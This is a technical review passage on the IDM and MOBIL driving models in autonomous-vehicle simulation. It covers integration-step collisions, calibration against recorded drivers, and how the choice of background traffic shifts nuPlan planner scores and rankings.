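The theorem treats time as continuous, but a simulator advances in steps. In the simplest method, the program moves each car at its old speed before applying the braking. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 m/s, with 0.8 metres between them, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. During the next step the car gets 1 metre closer, so the two overlap by 0.2 metres however hard the IDM brakes.

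A program can avoid this by working out the new speed first and moving the car at that speed. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* uses this order because it preserves a model's crash-free property, and cites a proof that the simpler order can make a car hit a stopped leader even if all the previous steps were safe. Other programs assume that acceleration stays constant during each step, which amounts to moving the car at the average of the old and new speeds. *Comparing Numerical Integration Schemes for Time-Continuous Car-Following Models* (2014) notes that the step length in this method can also serve as a reaction time. A modeller who lengthens the step to save computing power also makes the drivers slower to react.

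The choice of method matters less when cars keep long gaps. Bishi and colleagues gave the drivers in their motorway simulation a desired time gap of 3 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres, so the cars would seldom have come close enough for a single time step to determine whether they crashed.

Simulated cars can collide when researchers fit car-following models to recordings. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) used steps of 0.1 seconds and moved each car at its speed from the start of the step. Some combinations of parameter values made the simulated follower hit the leader, although no collision occurred in the recordings. The fitting procedure added a large penalty to these combinations so that the search would avoid them, and the program reset negative speeds to zero. This is standard practice, so a fitted model may avoid collisions partly because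 its parameters were selected to prevent them, and it may still crash in situations outside the recordings.

### What MOBIL's check leaves out

MOBIL's safety criterion protects the new follower only if that car brakes as the car-following model predicts. An IDM car does so because the same equation controls it, but an ego vehicle is controlled by its own planner and may brake differently.

With the textbook's motorway values, MOBIL's safety check allows a car to pull in 12.5 metres ahead of another when both are travelling at 25 m/s. The check assumes that the new follower will behave like an IDM car, braking at almost 4 m/s² to open up the gap. If a planner is driving the following car (the ego vehicle), it might instead hold its speed because the two speeds are equal. Suppose the car ahead then brakes to a stop, and the ego vehicle brakes just as hard but starts one second later. In that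 second it covers an extra 25 metres, twice the gap, and it hits the car in front. An IDM follower would have been safer because it would already have started to widen the gap.

MOBIL offers no protection when the planner changes lanes, because it does not control the ego vehicle. The planner can cut in at any distance, and the IDM car behind then faces the same problem as the car with the obstacle 40 metres ahead.

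The check also covers only a single moment. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) obtains the accelerations for MOBIL by running the IDM for one time step. Some simulators complete the lane change immediately. In *Line-of-Sight Obstruction Analysis for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Network Simulations in a Two-Lane Highway Scenario* (2013), for example, a car disappears from one lane and appears at the same point along the other. The check is accurate in that case, but the manoeuvre is unrealistic.

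If the simulator moves the car across gradually, a lane change that met MOBIL's safety limit at the start can become unsafe before the car reaches the new lane. In the earlier example, a car pulls out at 25 m/s while another approaches from 50 metres behind at 30 m/s. MOBIL predicts that the approaching car will need to brake at 3.1 m/s² and allows the change. If the manoeuvre takes four seconds, both cars hold their speeds, and the approaching car does not respond until the other is fully in its lane, the gap shrinks to 30 metres. The approaching car must then brake at about 9.3 m/s² under the IDM, more than twice the safe limit. A simulator can reduce the risk by making the approaching car respond as soon as the other begins to move over, but MOBIL does not specify this.

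The rule also does not prevent collisions between cars that change lanes at the same time. On a three-lane road, cars in the left and right lanes may be side by side with the middle lane clear between them. Each car's check finds the space empty because the other has not yet moved. If the program moves both cars in the same step, they end up in the same place. The program can prevent this by processing one car at a time and updating the positions after each move.

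*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019) simulated a three-lane road and added a random condition to MOBIL so that large numbers of cars would not all switch lanes at once. The condition was meant to make the traffic realistic. It makes simultaneous moves into the same space rarer but does not rule them out.

### Hidden hazards

An IDM car can respond only to the information the simulator gives it. Usually this includes the exact position of the car ahead, but some tests hide road users that a real driver couldn't see. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. Each one came from behind something that blocked the view, such as a parked car, and crossed the ego vehicle's path. The team could set both when the hazard came into view and when it would reach the point of conflict.

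In these tests the IDM drove the ego vehicle. The other traffic replayed its recorded movements and did not react. The IDM could brake at up to 8.3 m/s², and the program also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

To find out whether a collision was avoidable, the team tried up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. They called a test "anticipatory" if none of these worked once the hazard had come into view, but at least one would have worked had it been visible earlier. The table gives the share of anticipatory tests that ended in a collision with the hazard:

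| Hazard | Number of tests | Standard IDM, hazard hidden | Standard IDM, hazard visible earlier | Slower IDM, hazard hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 61 | 100% | 7.2% | 11.6% |
| Cyclist | 53 | 100% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| Vehicle | 31 | 100% | 3.7% | 11.1% |

The 100% figures follow almost directly from how the team chose the tests. They labelled each test by trying the manoeuvres from the position and speed of a reference vehicle, which the IDM also drove, with the same limits. The standard IDM car reached the hazard in much the same state, so by definition it had almost no way to avoid a crash.

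When Ma and colleagues made the obstructions transparent, the same car avoided most of the collisions, so most of them resulted from missing information, and the braking rule was adequate in those cases. A slower version, with 30% of the usual desired speed, also hit far fewer hidden hazards, but without a hazard it covered only 24 metres in four seconds in the pedestrian tests, compared with 41 for the standard version. A careful human driver would slow down near a row of parked cars and speed up again afterwards, but the standard IDM doesn't slow the car for a hazard that hasn't been detected yet.

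### Sideways contact

The guarantee covers only the gap to the car ahead in the same lane. A car can still be hit from the side or drive into something the program does not treat as the car ahead.

In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) tested an IDM-driven ego vehicle in the MetaDrive simulator. They started from 2,295 NHTSA reports of automated-vehicle crashes and kept the 235 that had a usable description and no movements that were hard to simulate, such as reversing. A program sorted these into 20 groups, and a language model wrote one scenario for each group. The other vehicles followed the IDM or a script that made them brake suddenly, in some cases after accelerating.

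The ego vehicle collided in four of the 20 scenarios on the first attempt. Three of the four were meant to include roadworks, and the language model had added roadworks to the fourth by mistake. Parashar and Fan observed that the IDM car reacted less to small obstacles such as traffic cones than to vehicles, and often hit the cones. These collisions are probably due more to how the simulator passes obstacles to the IDM than to the equation, which would make the car brake for a cone just as it does for another car if it were given the gap.

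For the other 16 scenarios, the language model adjusted the starting conditions once to make them more dangerous. The smallest distance between the vehicles fell in 14 of them. In a motorway scenario where another car drifted over from the next lane, the distance fell from 2.1 metres to 0.1. Parashar and Fan report that the IDM car avoided collisions with vehicles straight ahead but was prone to side collisions. Their evidence for the side collisions is weaker, because the example they give is a roundabout scenario for which they list a smallest distance of 3.6 metres before the adjustment and 8.0 metres after it.

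IDM cars can also come into conflict without a script when the road layout brings them together, as happened in the MetaDrive simulations that Li and colleagues used to train their risk model. At a junction, two IDM cars can approach the same point from different roads, each keeping a safe gap to the car ahead in its own lane. Unless the simulator adds a rule for giving way, neither car brakes for the other until the other is already in its path.

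## Whether the models match ordinary human driving

A simulated car can avoid every crash and still drive unlike a person, so researchers compare the models with recordings of ordinary, crash-free traffic. Once fitted to such recordings, the IDM often keeps roughly the same gaps as human drivers in congested traffic. However, it overreacts when another car cuts in, and MOBIL misses more than half of the lane changes that drivers make.

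### Fitting a model to recorded drivers

A fair test of the IDM needs parameter values that suit the recorded drivers. Researchers find these values by *calibration*. They take a recording of one car following another, let the car ahead repeat its recorded movement, and replace the follower with an IDM car that starts from the same position and speed. They then adjust the parameters until the simulated gap stays as close as possible to the recorded one. A common measure of the mismatch is

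error = √(average of ((simulated gap − recorded gap) / recorded gap)²)

Because each error is divided by the gap, an error of 1 metre at a gap of 5 metres counts as much as an error of 10 metres at a gap of 50. A model with several adjustable parameters can match a recording partly by luck, so researchers should test it on recordings they did not use to fit it.

*Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, a review by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), reports that fitting models to gaps over a whole trajectory is more reliable than fitting them to speeds or accelerations, and that the recording should last at least 300 seconds. In one broad comparison cited in the review, the IDM had low errors in speed and acceleration, while Gipps's model reproduced gaps slightly better.

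The IDM does much worse at predicting what a driver will do in the next second. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, used recordings of about 3,000 drivers on two Californian motorways to predict each car's acceleration 0.8 seconds ahead. They scored models by the share of the variation in acceleration they explained, so a model that always predicts the average scores zero. The IDM scored −68%, while the best formula their computer search found scored 33%.

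The −68% probably exaggerates the IDM's weakness. The test left out moments when drivers were barely accelerating or braking, which are the easiest to predict. The fitting may also have gone wrong, since it could have set the IDM's maximum acceleration as low as 0.2 m/s², which would have kept most predictions near zero and probably scored better. Abassi and colleagues instead blame the form of the equation, because three of the five fitted parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges. Even their best formula left two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Some of that is measurement noise, but much of it may be variation in how people drive.

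### Sixty sequences of congested driving

*Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* compared five models in motorway jams: the IDM, a cruise-control version of it, Gipps's model, the optimal-velocity model and a model closely related to the optimal-velocity model. The recordings came from 160 drivers near Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose cars had forward-facing radar. The researchers looked for sequences in which a driver braked at least once every 90 seconds and averaged no more than 40 km/h between brakings. They found 60, totalling about two hours, in which the radar tracked the same car ahead throughout.

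With parameters from earlier studies of faster traffic, none of the five models consistently followed the recorded drivers. Gipps's model did worst, mainly because its minimum distance of 7.8 metres was too long for a jam. The researchers then fitted one set of parameters per model to all the drivers. The errors fell for every model, and the five performed about equally well, except that the optimal-velocity model and a related model produced collisions.

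The test was lenient because the researchers scored the models on the same sequences they had used to fit them. They also dropped three sequences in which drivers were reacting to cars they expected to merge from the next lane. None of the models takes account of such cars, so dropping these sequences makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also excludes a part of ordinary driving that the models got wrong.

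The fitted IDM driver had a desired speed of 144 km/h, a desired time gap of 2.05 seconds and a comfortable braking rate of only 0.5 m/s². The desired speed is poorly determined because it hardly affects acceleration in a jam. At 40 km/h, lowering it from 144 to 80 km/h changes the acceleration by about 0.06 m/s². The cruise-control version fitted about as well with a desired speed of 50 km/h and a time gap of 1.25 seconds. Two very different simulated drivers can therefore match the same recordings, but they would produce very different traffic on an open road.

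Video and pedal data showed that when the models went wrong, many drivers were coasting, with no foot on either pedal while the car slowly lost speed. The models adjust their acceleration continuously, so they did not reproduce the large gaps that opened and closed as people coasted. In very slow traffic, one driver repeatedly let the car creep forward on its idling engine, which can move it at up to about 1.5 m/s. Such habits may have little effect on the length of a queue, but a planner waiting to merge might find openings in front of coasting drivers that would not appear in IDM traffic.

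People also tolerated short gaps. After changing lanes, one driver kept the same speed close behind the car ahead, while the models slowed down to restore their distance. When the car ahead then braked, the driver had to brake hard. Another driver stopped 3.5 metres behind the car ahead and, later in the same jam, just over half a metre behind it. The fitted IDM car always stops about 4.3 metres behind. Some of the other mismatches occurred while drivers were distracted, for instance by a phone.

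### Variation between drivers and within one driver

Modellers can represent differences between drivers by giving each IDM car its own parameters, but one driver's behaviour also changes from minute to minute. Zhou and colleagues list neglect of both kinds of variation among the model's main limitations.

Variation in each driver's own behaviour affects how disturbances grow along a line of cars. In experiments with lines of 25 and 51 cars in Hefei, China, fluctuations grew quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly towards the back. In the IDM they grow slowly at first and then increasingly fast. A likely reason is that every real driver adds some unsteadiness, even behind a car that holds its speed, whereas IDM cars only pass on and amplify disturbances from ahead. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of a 25-car experiment in which this growth depended mainly on random variation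 and on how drivers adapted their speed, and hardly at all on reaction delays.

Adding simple random noise to the IDM is enough to reproduce the observed pattern, as is letting drivers change their acceleration only now and then. The Human Driver Model's drifting misjudgements also produce such variation. But models with noise are harder to calibrate because each run produces a different trajectory, so a mismatch may be due to chance or wrong parameters. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to compare these models with noise-free ones. Noise that reproduces everyday unsteadiness may also lack the rare, very large deviations that matter most for crashes.

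### Braking from a kilometre away

In *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, Wen-Long Jin judges the IDM by a list of principles. A car should keep a minimum distance and a minimum time gap, never drive backwards, obey the speed limit, and accelerate and brake within comfortable limits. It should also need no more room to stop than a driver's reaction and comfortable braking require. Within these limits, it should go as fast as it can. In steady traffic, its speed should depend only on how closely the cars are spaced.

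Jin finds that the IDM generally keeps its minimum distance but breaks two of the other principles. Besides rolling back slightly at the end of a stop, the car starts braking too early. With a reaction time of one second and comfortable braking at 1.67 m/s², a car travelling at 120 km/h needs

33.3 + 33.3² / (2 × 1.67) ≈ 366 metres

to stop. In Jin's simulation, the IDM car began slowing down more than 1,000 metres before a stationary car. An IDM car at its desired speed brakes for a stationary obstacle at any distance, because the free-road term is then zero and the braking term never quite disappears.

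However, the early braking is very gentle. With Jin's parameter values, a car travelling at 120 km/h with 1,000 metres to go brakes at about 0.23 m/s². The 366 metres also come from a formula, so the comparison doesn't show where people start to slow down. A driver who sees a red light far ahead may well lift off the accelerator early. Jin's practical concern is that engineers time amber lights for human stopping distances, and an automated car that brakes like the IDM would not match those distances.

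### A car that cuts in

The IDM's departure from human driving is much larger when another car cuts in. Suppose a car is travelling at its desired speed of 120 km/h and another moves in 10 metres ahead at the same speed. With the textbook's motorway values, the desired gap is 35.3 metres, so the IDM brakes at

1.0 × (35.3 / 10)² ≈ 12.5 m/s²

That is more than tyres can normally deliver, even on a dry road. Most people would ease off the accelerator or brake lightly and let the gap widen. Treiber and Kesting regard the situation as only mildly critical, because the cars are not getting closer and drivers trust the car ahead not to make an emergency stop. They designed the IDM for the worst case, in which the car ahead does make an emergency stop.

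This overreaction also limits the lane changes that MOBIL allows. At 120 km/h, a safe braking limit of 4 m/s² rules out pulling in less than about 18 metres ahead of an IDM car travelling at the same speed, so cars controlled by both models never cut in this closely. If a planner does, the IDM car behind it brakes far harder than a person probably would.

Treiber and Kesting repair the model in two steps. The first is the Improved Intelligent Driver Model, which compares the desired gap with the actual one through their ratio, z = d/s. At or below the desired speed, its acceleration is

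a × (1 − z²) when z is 1 or more

f × (1 − z^(2a/f)) when z is less than 1

where f is the IDM's free-road acceleration. Both expressions are zero when z is 1, so the car settles at exactly its desired gap. At 100 km/h that is 30 metres, compared with 41 under the original IDM. But the improved version still brakes at 11.5 m/s² in the cut-in.

The second step, the cruise-control version, deals with cut-ins. It calculates the highest acceleration that would avoid a collision if both cars kept their accelerations constant and the follower reacted without delay. If the follower is closing in and both cars are still moving when they come closest, this acceleration is

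h = leader's acceleration − Δv² / (2s)

In the example, the leader's acceleration and the speed difference Δv are both zero, so h is zero and no braking is necessary. If the improved model's acceleration, i, is at least h, the car uses i. Otherwise its acceleration is

(1 − c) × i + c × [h + b × tanh((i − h)/b)]

The tanh function levels off at −1, so the part in square brackets never falls more than the comfortable deceleration b below h. The "coolness factor", c, sets how far the driver trusts the car ahead to keep its present acceleration. At c = 0, the car behaves like the improved model. At c = 1 it relies entirely on the constant-acceleration assumption, which Treiber and Kesting consider reckless at very small gaps. They recommend 0.99. The table shows the initial braking when the other car moves in 10 metres ahead, either at the same speed or at 90 km/h:

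| Coolness factor | Other car at 120 km/h | Other car at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 m/s² | 220 m/s² |
| 0.99 | 1.6 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² |
| 1 | 1.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |

At the recommended setting, the car brakes comfortably when the speeds are equal and still makes something like an emergency stop for the slower car. This is much closer to what one would expect of a person, although Treiber and Kesting base their argument on plausibility and do not compare the response with recorded cut-ins. The 60 congested sequences can't show whether people respond this way either, because the researchers started a new sequence whenever the car ahead changed.

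A more human response is also riskier, because a driver who had only eased off would probably hit the car ahead if it suddenly braked hard.

### MOBIL against recorded lane changes

In *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers*, Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux (2022) tested MOBIL on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They took one snapshot of each of 9,125 cars on stretches with two lanes in each direction. If a car was about to change lanes, they used a snapshot from two seconds before it crossed the line. They fitted the parameters of MOBIL and the underlying IDM to 80% of the snapshots, tested the fitted model on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. They gave a small neural network the same information, which was the distances and speed differences between the car and its four neighbours.

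| Error | MOBIL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed moves to the left, to overtake | 54.5% | 22.8% |
| Missed moves back to the right | 54.9% | 33.3% |
| False alarms, cars staying in the right lane | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| False alarms, cars staying in the left lane | 2.2% | 1.9% |

False alarms were rare partly because lane changes were rare. Predicting that no car would ever leave the right lane would have been wrong about 14% of the time, and MOBIL was wrong about 10% of the time. MOBIL therefore has some predictive value, but the network made much better predictions from the same measurements.

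The fitted parameters are also hard to believe. For cars in the left lane, the best-fitting desired time gap was about 4 seconds, although the cars in the recordings kept 2.4 seconds on average. With the longer gap, the model would predict lane changes slightly better, but simulated cars would follow others unrealistically. The fitted politeness factor for the right lane was 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would have almost the same spread, so the recordings are very weak evidence of how considerate drivers are.

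MOBIL did even worse on the Californian recordings. Abassi and colleagues tested how well models predicted whether each driver would move left, move right or stay, averaging the accuracy over the three choices. MOBIL scored 37.6%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. A formula fitted to other drivers in the same data scored 67.4%. Some drivers may have been heading for an exit, a motive that the basic version of MOBIL leaves out.

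MOBIL's equations suggest that it often changes lanes too early, although snapshot tests can't measure the timing of its lane changes. In Khelfa and colleagues' snapshots, the overtaking cars were on average 59 metres behind the vehicle ahead and closing at 6.4 m/s. With the textbook's motorway values, a threshold of 0.2 m/s² and a clear lane to the left, a selfish MOBIL driver travelling at 30 m/s and closing at the same rate would pull out about 247 metres behind the slower vehicle, almost half a minute earlier. The comparison is rough because some of the real drivers had probably been waiting for a gap. Raising the threshold to 1.56 m/s², the value that Khelfa and colleagues fitted for overtaking, reduces the distance to about 88 metres.

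*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) also uses the highD recordings, but doesn't fit MOBIL to them because they contain too few lane changes to estimate its parameters reliably. Instead, each simulated driver gets parameters drawn at random from close to the standard values. This makes the drivers differ from one another, but nobody has checked those differences against the recorded drivers.

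*Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions* (de Roodt, 2025) argues that most rule-based lane-change models focus on the decision to change lanes because they serve traffic-flow studies. They rarely model the steering and speed changes that follow, or how two drivers adjust to each other during the manoeuvre. Even if such a model predicted every decision correctly, it would leave out movements that the planner of a vehicle in the next lane has to respond to.

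### Closer to cruise control than to a person

The recordings support Treiber and Kesting's view that the IDM is closer to adaptive cruise control than to a human driver. Zhou and colleagues also describe a method for distinguishing automated cars from human-driven ones by how well a calibrated IDM fits their driving, which can work only if the fit differs between the two groups.

The IDM is an idealised cruise control, though. Another study in their survey estimated that real cruise-control systems have response times comparable to those of human drivers. Adding a reaction time, as the Human Driver Model does, would bring the IDM closer to both real cruise control and human drivers, but the simulated driver would still never coast.

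## Whether the choice of traffic changes a planner's score

Replacing the background traffic often changes a planner's score by several points out of 100. The planners' ranking changes much less, except in dense lane-change tests and in scenarios chosen because they are hard. It is also unclear which traffic gives the right score. Learned traffic looks more like recorded driving than IDM traffic does, but when two learned models replaced the same IDM cars, they changed the same planners' scores in opposite directions.

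### How nuPlan scores a planner

Each nuPlan scenario starts from a moment in the benchmark's recordings, which cover 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner then drives for 15 seconds. Karnchanachari and colleagues give it a mark from 0 to 1 for each of four qualities and average the marks with these weights:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeping enough time to collision | 5 |
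| Progress along the route | 5 |
| Obeying the speed limit | 4 |
| Comfort | 2 |

They multiply the average by the mark for at-fault collisions described earlier and by three more marks. Leaving the drivable area or making almost no progress reduces the score to zero, and driving in an oncoming lane halves it or reduces it to zero.

Suppose a planner keeps a safe time to collision, obeys the speed limit and covers 80% of the expected distance, but drives too jerkily to earn any marks for comfort. Its average is

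(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16 ≈ 0.81

If the planner also strays into an oncoming lane and gets half marks for direction, its score falls to 0.41. A planner's overall score is its average over all scenarios. Most papers multiply this average by 100.

Other cars can affect whether a planner collides, as well as its time to collision, progress and comfort, which together make up three-quarters of the weighted average. The choice of traffic could therefore change the score substantially.

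In nuPlan's IDM traffic, every background car follows the centre line of its lane and adjusts only its speed. If a car cut in ahead of the ego vehicle in the recording, its IDM replacement stays in its lane, so the planner never faces the cut-in. If the planner merges, the IDM cars in the next lane react late and then tend to brake too hard. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), which tests its own planner in this traffic, also warns that the reactions can be unnatural.

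### Log replay and IDM traffic

The most commonly used set of nuPlan scenarios, Val14, has about 1,100 of them, with up to 100 for each of 14 types, such as changing lanes or following another car. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, compared 13 planners on Val14 in log replay, in IDM traffic and in traffic driven by the learned model SMART. They took the log-replay scores from earlier papers and ran the other tests themselves. The table shows seven of the planners, along with the path that the human driver took in the recording:

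| Planner | Type | Log replay | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| PLUTO | Learned, with rules | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | Learned by imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned by imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 94 | 93 | 90 |
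| Recorded human path | – | 94 | 80 | 76 |

PDM-Closed scored the same in log replay and IDM traffic, while PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner scored 7 or 8 points lower in IDM traffic. The latter two learned to copy human drivers from recorded traffic. *CaRL* (2025), the paper that introduced the CaRL planner, suggests that planners trained this way have difficulty adapting to IDM cars. CaRL itself learned by driving among IDM cars in the simulator, and it scored only a point lower in IDM traffic than in log replay.

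Log replay may also overrate the imitation planners. The recorded cars were reacting to a human driver, so a planner that does what the human did will rarely get in their way. We can't tell from the 7-point drop how much log replay overrates the Diffusion Planner and how much IDM traffic underrates it.

The recorded human path lost 14 points in IDM traffic. This loss roughly measures how far IDM traffic departs from what happened on the road. It isn't evidence of poor driving, because a recorded path can't respond when the IDM car ahead sets off later than the real one did.

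### Does IDM traffic favour PDM-Closed?

At every step, PDM-Closed proposes several trajectories along the centre of its lane, some shifted slightly to one side. It uses the IDM with various target speeds to set the speed along each one. It then simulates the proposals, assuming that all other cars keep their current velocity, and follows the one that scores best on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort. A version with a learned correction for the more distant part of the path won nuPlan's first public contest.

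A planner that uses the IDM might have an advantage when the surrounding cars use it too. Karnchanachari and colleagues raise this concern about their own baseline planner, which follows a lane centre and uses the IDM to set its speed. It scored 73 in log replay and 76 in IDM traffic, while their two learned planners each scored one point lower in IDM traffic than in log replay.

The Val14 scores show little sign that PDM-Closed benefits from IDM traffic. It did just as well in log replay, where no background car follows the IDM. When SMART replaced the IDM cars, it lost 4 points, close to the 13-planner average of 3.9. It should have lost more than other planners if it owed its high score to IDM traffic.

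PDM-Closed has another advantage, which doesn't depend on the traffic. It chooses among its proposals by criteria close to those nuPlan uses for scoring, so it is in effect optimising its own score. An imitation planner is trained to drive like the human in the recording, whether or not that raises its score.

### Replacing the IDM with SMART

Hagedorn and colleagues trained the smaller version of SMART on nuPlan's recordings and used it to move all the background vehicles. The program chooses a new movement for each car every half-second, so a car travelling at 10 m/s covers up to 5 metres before it can respond to the planner's actions. It always picks the most probable movement, which makes the tests repeatable but the traffic less varied.

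On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, and the IDM planner stayed at 77. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic overestimates planners' performance and distorts their rankings. The lower scores support the claim of overestimation only if SMART's cars behave more like real ones than IDM's do. Prediction errors in SMART, a learned model, could also lower the scores by putting cars where no sensible driver would be.

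The claim about rankings is too strong for Val14. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 planners, only GC-PGP and PDM-Open change order between IDM and SMART traffic, and these are two weak planners that were a point apart. A few other pairs become tied or stop being tied. On Test14-hard, a set of about 280 difficult scenarios, two pairs change order.

Hagedorn and colleagues also report that the change lowers imitation planners' scores most on easy scenarios and rule-based planners' scores most on hard ones. The rule-based result is an average of only two planners, and only one of them fits the pattern. The simple IDM planner lost nothing on the easier Val14 and 7 points on Test14-hard, but PDM-Closed lost 4 points on Val14 and 2 on Test14-hard.

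Overall scores can hide large changes in particular situations. With SMART traffic, the IDM planner gained 12 points in pick-up and drop-off areas and 9 in lane changes, but lost 16 near groups of vehicles. When an IDM planner drives among IDM cars, none of them respond to vehicles in the next lane, so a car can suddenly appear in front of another and force it to brake hard. SMART's cars respond to vehicles in all directions, which helps even a planner that ignores the next lane.

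PDM-Closed lost the most points in situations that seem simple, dropping 14 when following another car and 10 when standing in traffic. Its collision score hardly changed, while its progress score fell by about 3 points. One possible reason is that it can't change lanes. In an example from Hagedorn and colleagues, a car controlled by SMART turns right and stops at the side of the road, and CaRL steers around it. PDM-Closed may get stuck behind such cars. Whether that counts against PDM-Closed depends on how often real drivers stop like this, which the comparison doesn't address.

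### nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* replaces IDM cars with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible trajectories remain. The model doesn't control every car. The program first calculates how strongly each one interacts with the ego vehicle:

interaction = w₁ × exp(−distance / threshold) + w₂ × (speed difference / largest speed difference) + w₃ × (1 − |cos(angle between headings)|)

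The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. A car scores highly if it is close, moving at a very different speed or crossing the ego vehicle's path at a right angle. The model moves the cars with the highest scores, and the rest repeat their recorded movements.

Unlike IDM cars, the learned cars can change lanes, cut in, and make room for or yield to other vehicles. In one junction scene, an IDM car keeps to the centre of its lane and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, whereas the learned car adjusts its turn to leave room. Another IDM car at the junction forces its way through, while the learned car in its place yields.

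On Test14-random, a set of randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 in IDM traffic and 91 in the new traffic. The Diffusion Planner rose from 83 to 88 and PlanTF from 79 to 85, but all eight planners stayed in the same order.

On Test14-hard, the planners' ranking did change. The Diffusion Planner rose from third place to first and PlanTF from fifth to second, while PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid, its variant with a learned correction, fell behind both. *nuPlan-R* takes this as a sign that the new traffic is fairer to learned planners and better at testing interaction.

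Other papers' results on the same scenarios suggest a simpler explanation. The table combines the IDM and new scores from *nuPlan-R* with log-replay scores from Distelzweig and colleagues and SMART scores from Hagedorn and colleagues. The three papers' own IDM scores for these planners differ by less than 4 points, so the columns are roughly comparable:

| Planner, on Test14-hard | IDM | nuPlan-R traffic | Log replay | SMART |
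|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 67 | 65 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 67 | 66 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 76 | 76 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 73 | 70 | 58 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |

Every planner's score in nuPlan-R's traffic is within 4 points of its score in log replay, and on Test14-random four of the five are within 1 point. Switching from IDM cars to nuPlan-R's learned cars therefore has almost the same effect on scores as switching back to log replay. This is understandable, because many of the cars repeat the recording and the model learned to reproduce it. The recorded human path scores 94 on Test14-random in nuPlan-R's traffic, compared with 76 among IDM cars.

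SMART, which moves every vehicle, gives the Diffusion Planner a score about 5 points lower than IDM traffic does, on the same scenarios where nuPlan-R's traffic raises it by 7. Both learned models are supposed to be more realistic than the IDM, so these results leave it unclear whether IDM traffic makes the Diffusion Planner's score too high or too low.

The way researchers selected scenarios for Test14-hard probably exaggerates the drop in PDM-Closed's score. They ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 where it scored lowest. They probably did this in log replay, since PDM-Closed scores 65 on the set in log replay and 75 in IDM traffic. If so, the set consists of scenes where PDM-Closed drives poorly among replayed cars, and it will drive poorly again in traffic that resembles log replay. Other planners' scores don't have this bias, because nobody chose the scenes for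 those planners' failures.

*nuPlan-R* also introduces two measures that make a planner's weaknesses easier to see. The success rate is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and the pass rate is the share in which every core mark exceeds 0.5. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed and PlanTF had similar success rates, 81% and 79%, but PDM-Closed more often did badly on at least one core mark, so its pass rate was 47%, compared with 67% for PlanTF.

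### Changing lanes in dense traffic

Traffic matters more when the planner has to negotiate for space. Hagedorn and colleagues used 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a set that adds difficult situations to nuPlan's recordings. Ten scenarios had light traffic, ten had medium traffic and ten had dense traffic. In the dense ones, several planners' scores collapsed when SMART replaced the IDM:

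| Planner | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 74 | 42 |
| DTPP | 73 | 24 |
| CaRL | 66 | 29 |
| IDM planner | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 46 |

The IDM planner, the simplest of the five, went from fourth place to first. CaRL, the best planner on Val14, lost 37 points, perhaps because it had trained only among IDM cars. But with ten scenarios, a single complete failure can lower a planner's score by up to 10 points, and two planners not in the table, the Diffusion Planner and GameFormer, improved by about 10 points.

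A planner can score high in these tests without being able to change lanes. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scored 61 or 62 at all three densities in IDM traffic, presumably by staying in its lane and driving safely.

Distelzweig and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using the same kind of lane-change scenarios to test SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, and their own planner, BIBeR. SPDM assumes that other cars will hold their velocity whatever it does. BIBeR starts from the same proposals but estimates how other drivers would respond to each one. SPDM scored higher in IDM traffic (84 to 81), but BIBeR scored higher in SMART traffic (70 to 63).

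This is the best evidence that IDM traffic favours planners of PDM-Closed's type. BIBeR estimates whether a driver in the next lane will make room, which is of little use with IDM cars because they don't respond until the ego vehicle is in front of them. The evidence covers only 30 scenarios and one learned model of how drivers respond.

Distelzweig and colleagues offer another explanation, which their results support less well. They argue that the constant-velocity assumption suits IDM cars unusually well because it predicts their positions better than a learned predictor does. But they measured the error only 0.1 seconds ahead. In that time, a car that starts braking at 3 m/s² ends up just 1.5 centimetres from its constant-velocity forecast, so the forecast would look good in almost any traffic. They also tried a version of BIBeR that uses constant-velocity forecasts to discard risky proposals.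 On Test14-hard, this raised the score by 3 points in IDM traffic and by 7 in log replay, so the benefit was not specific to IDM cars.

### Collisions in AETHER

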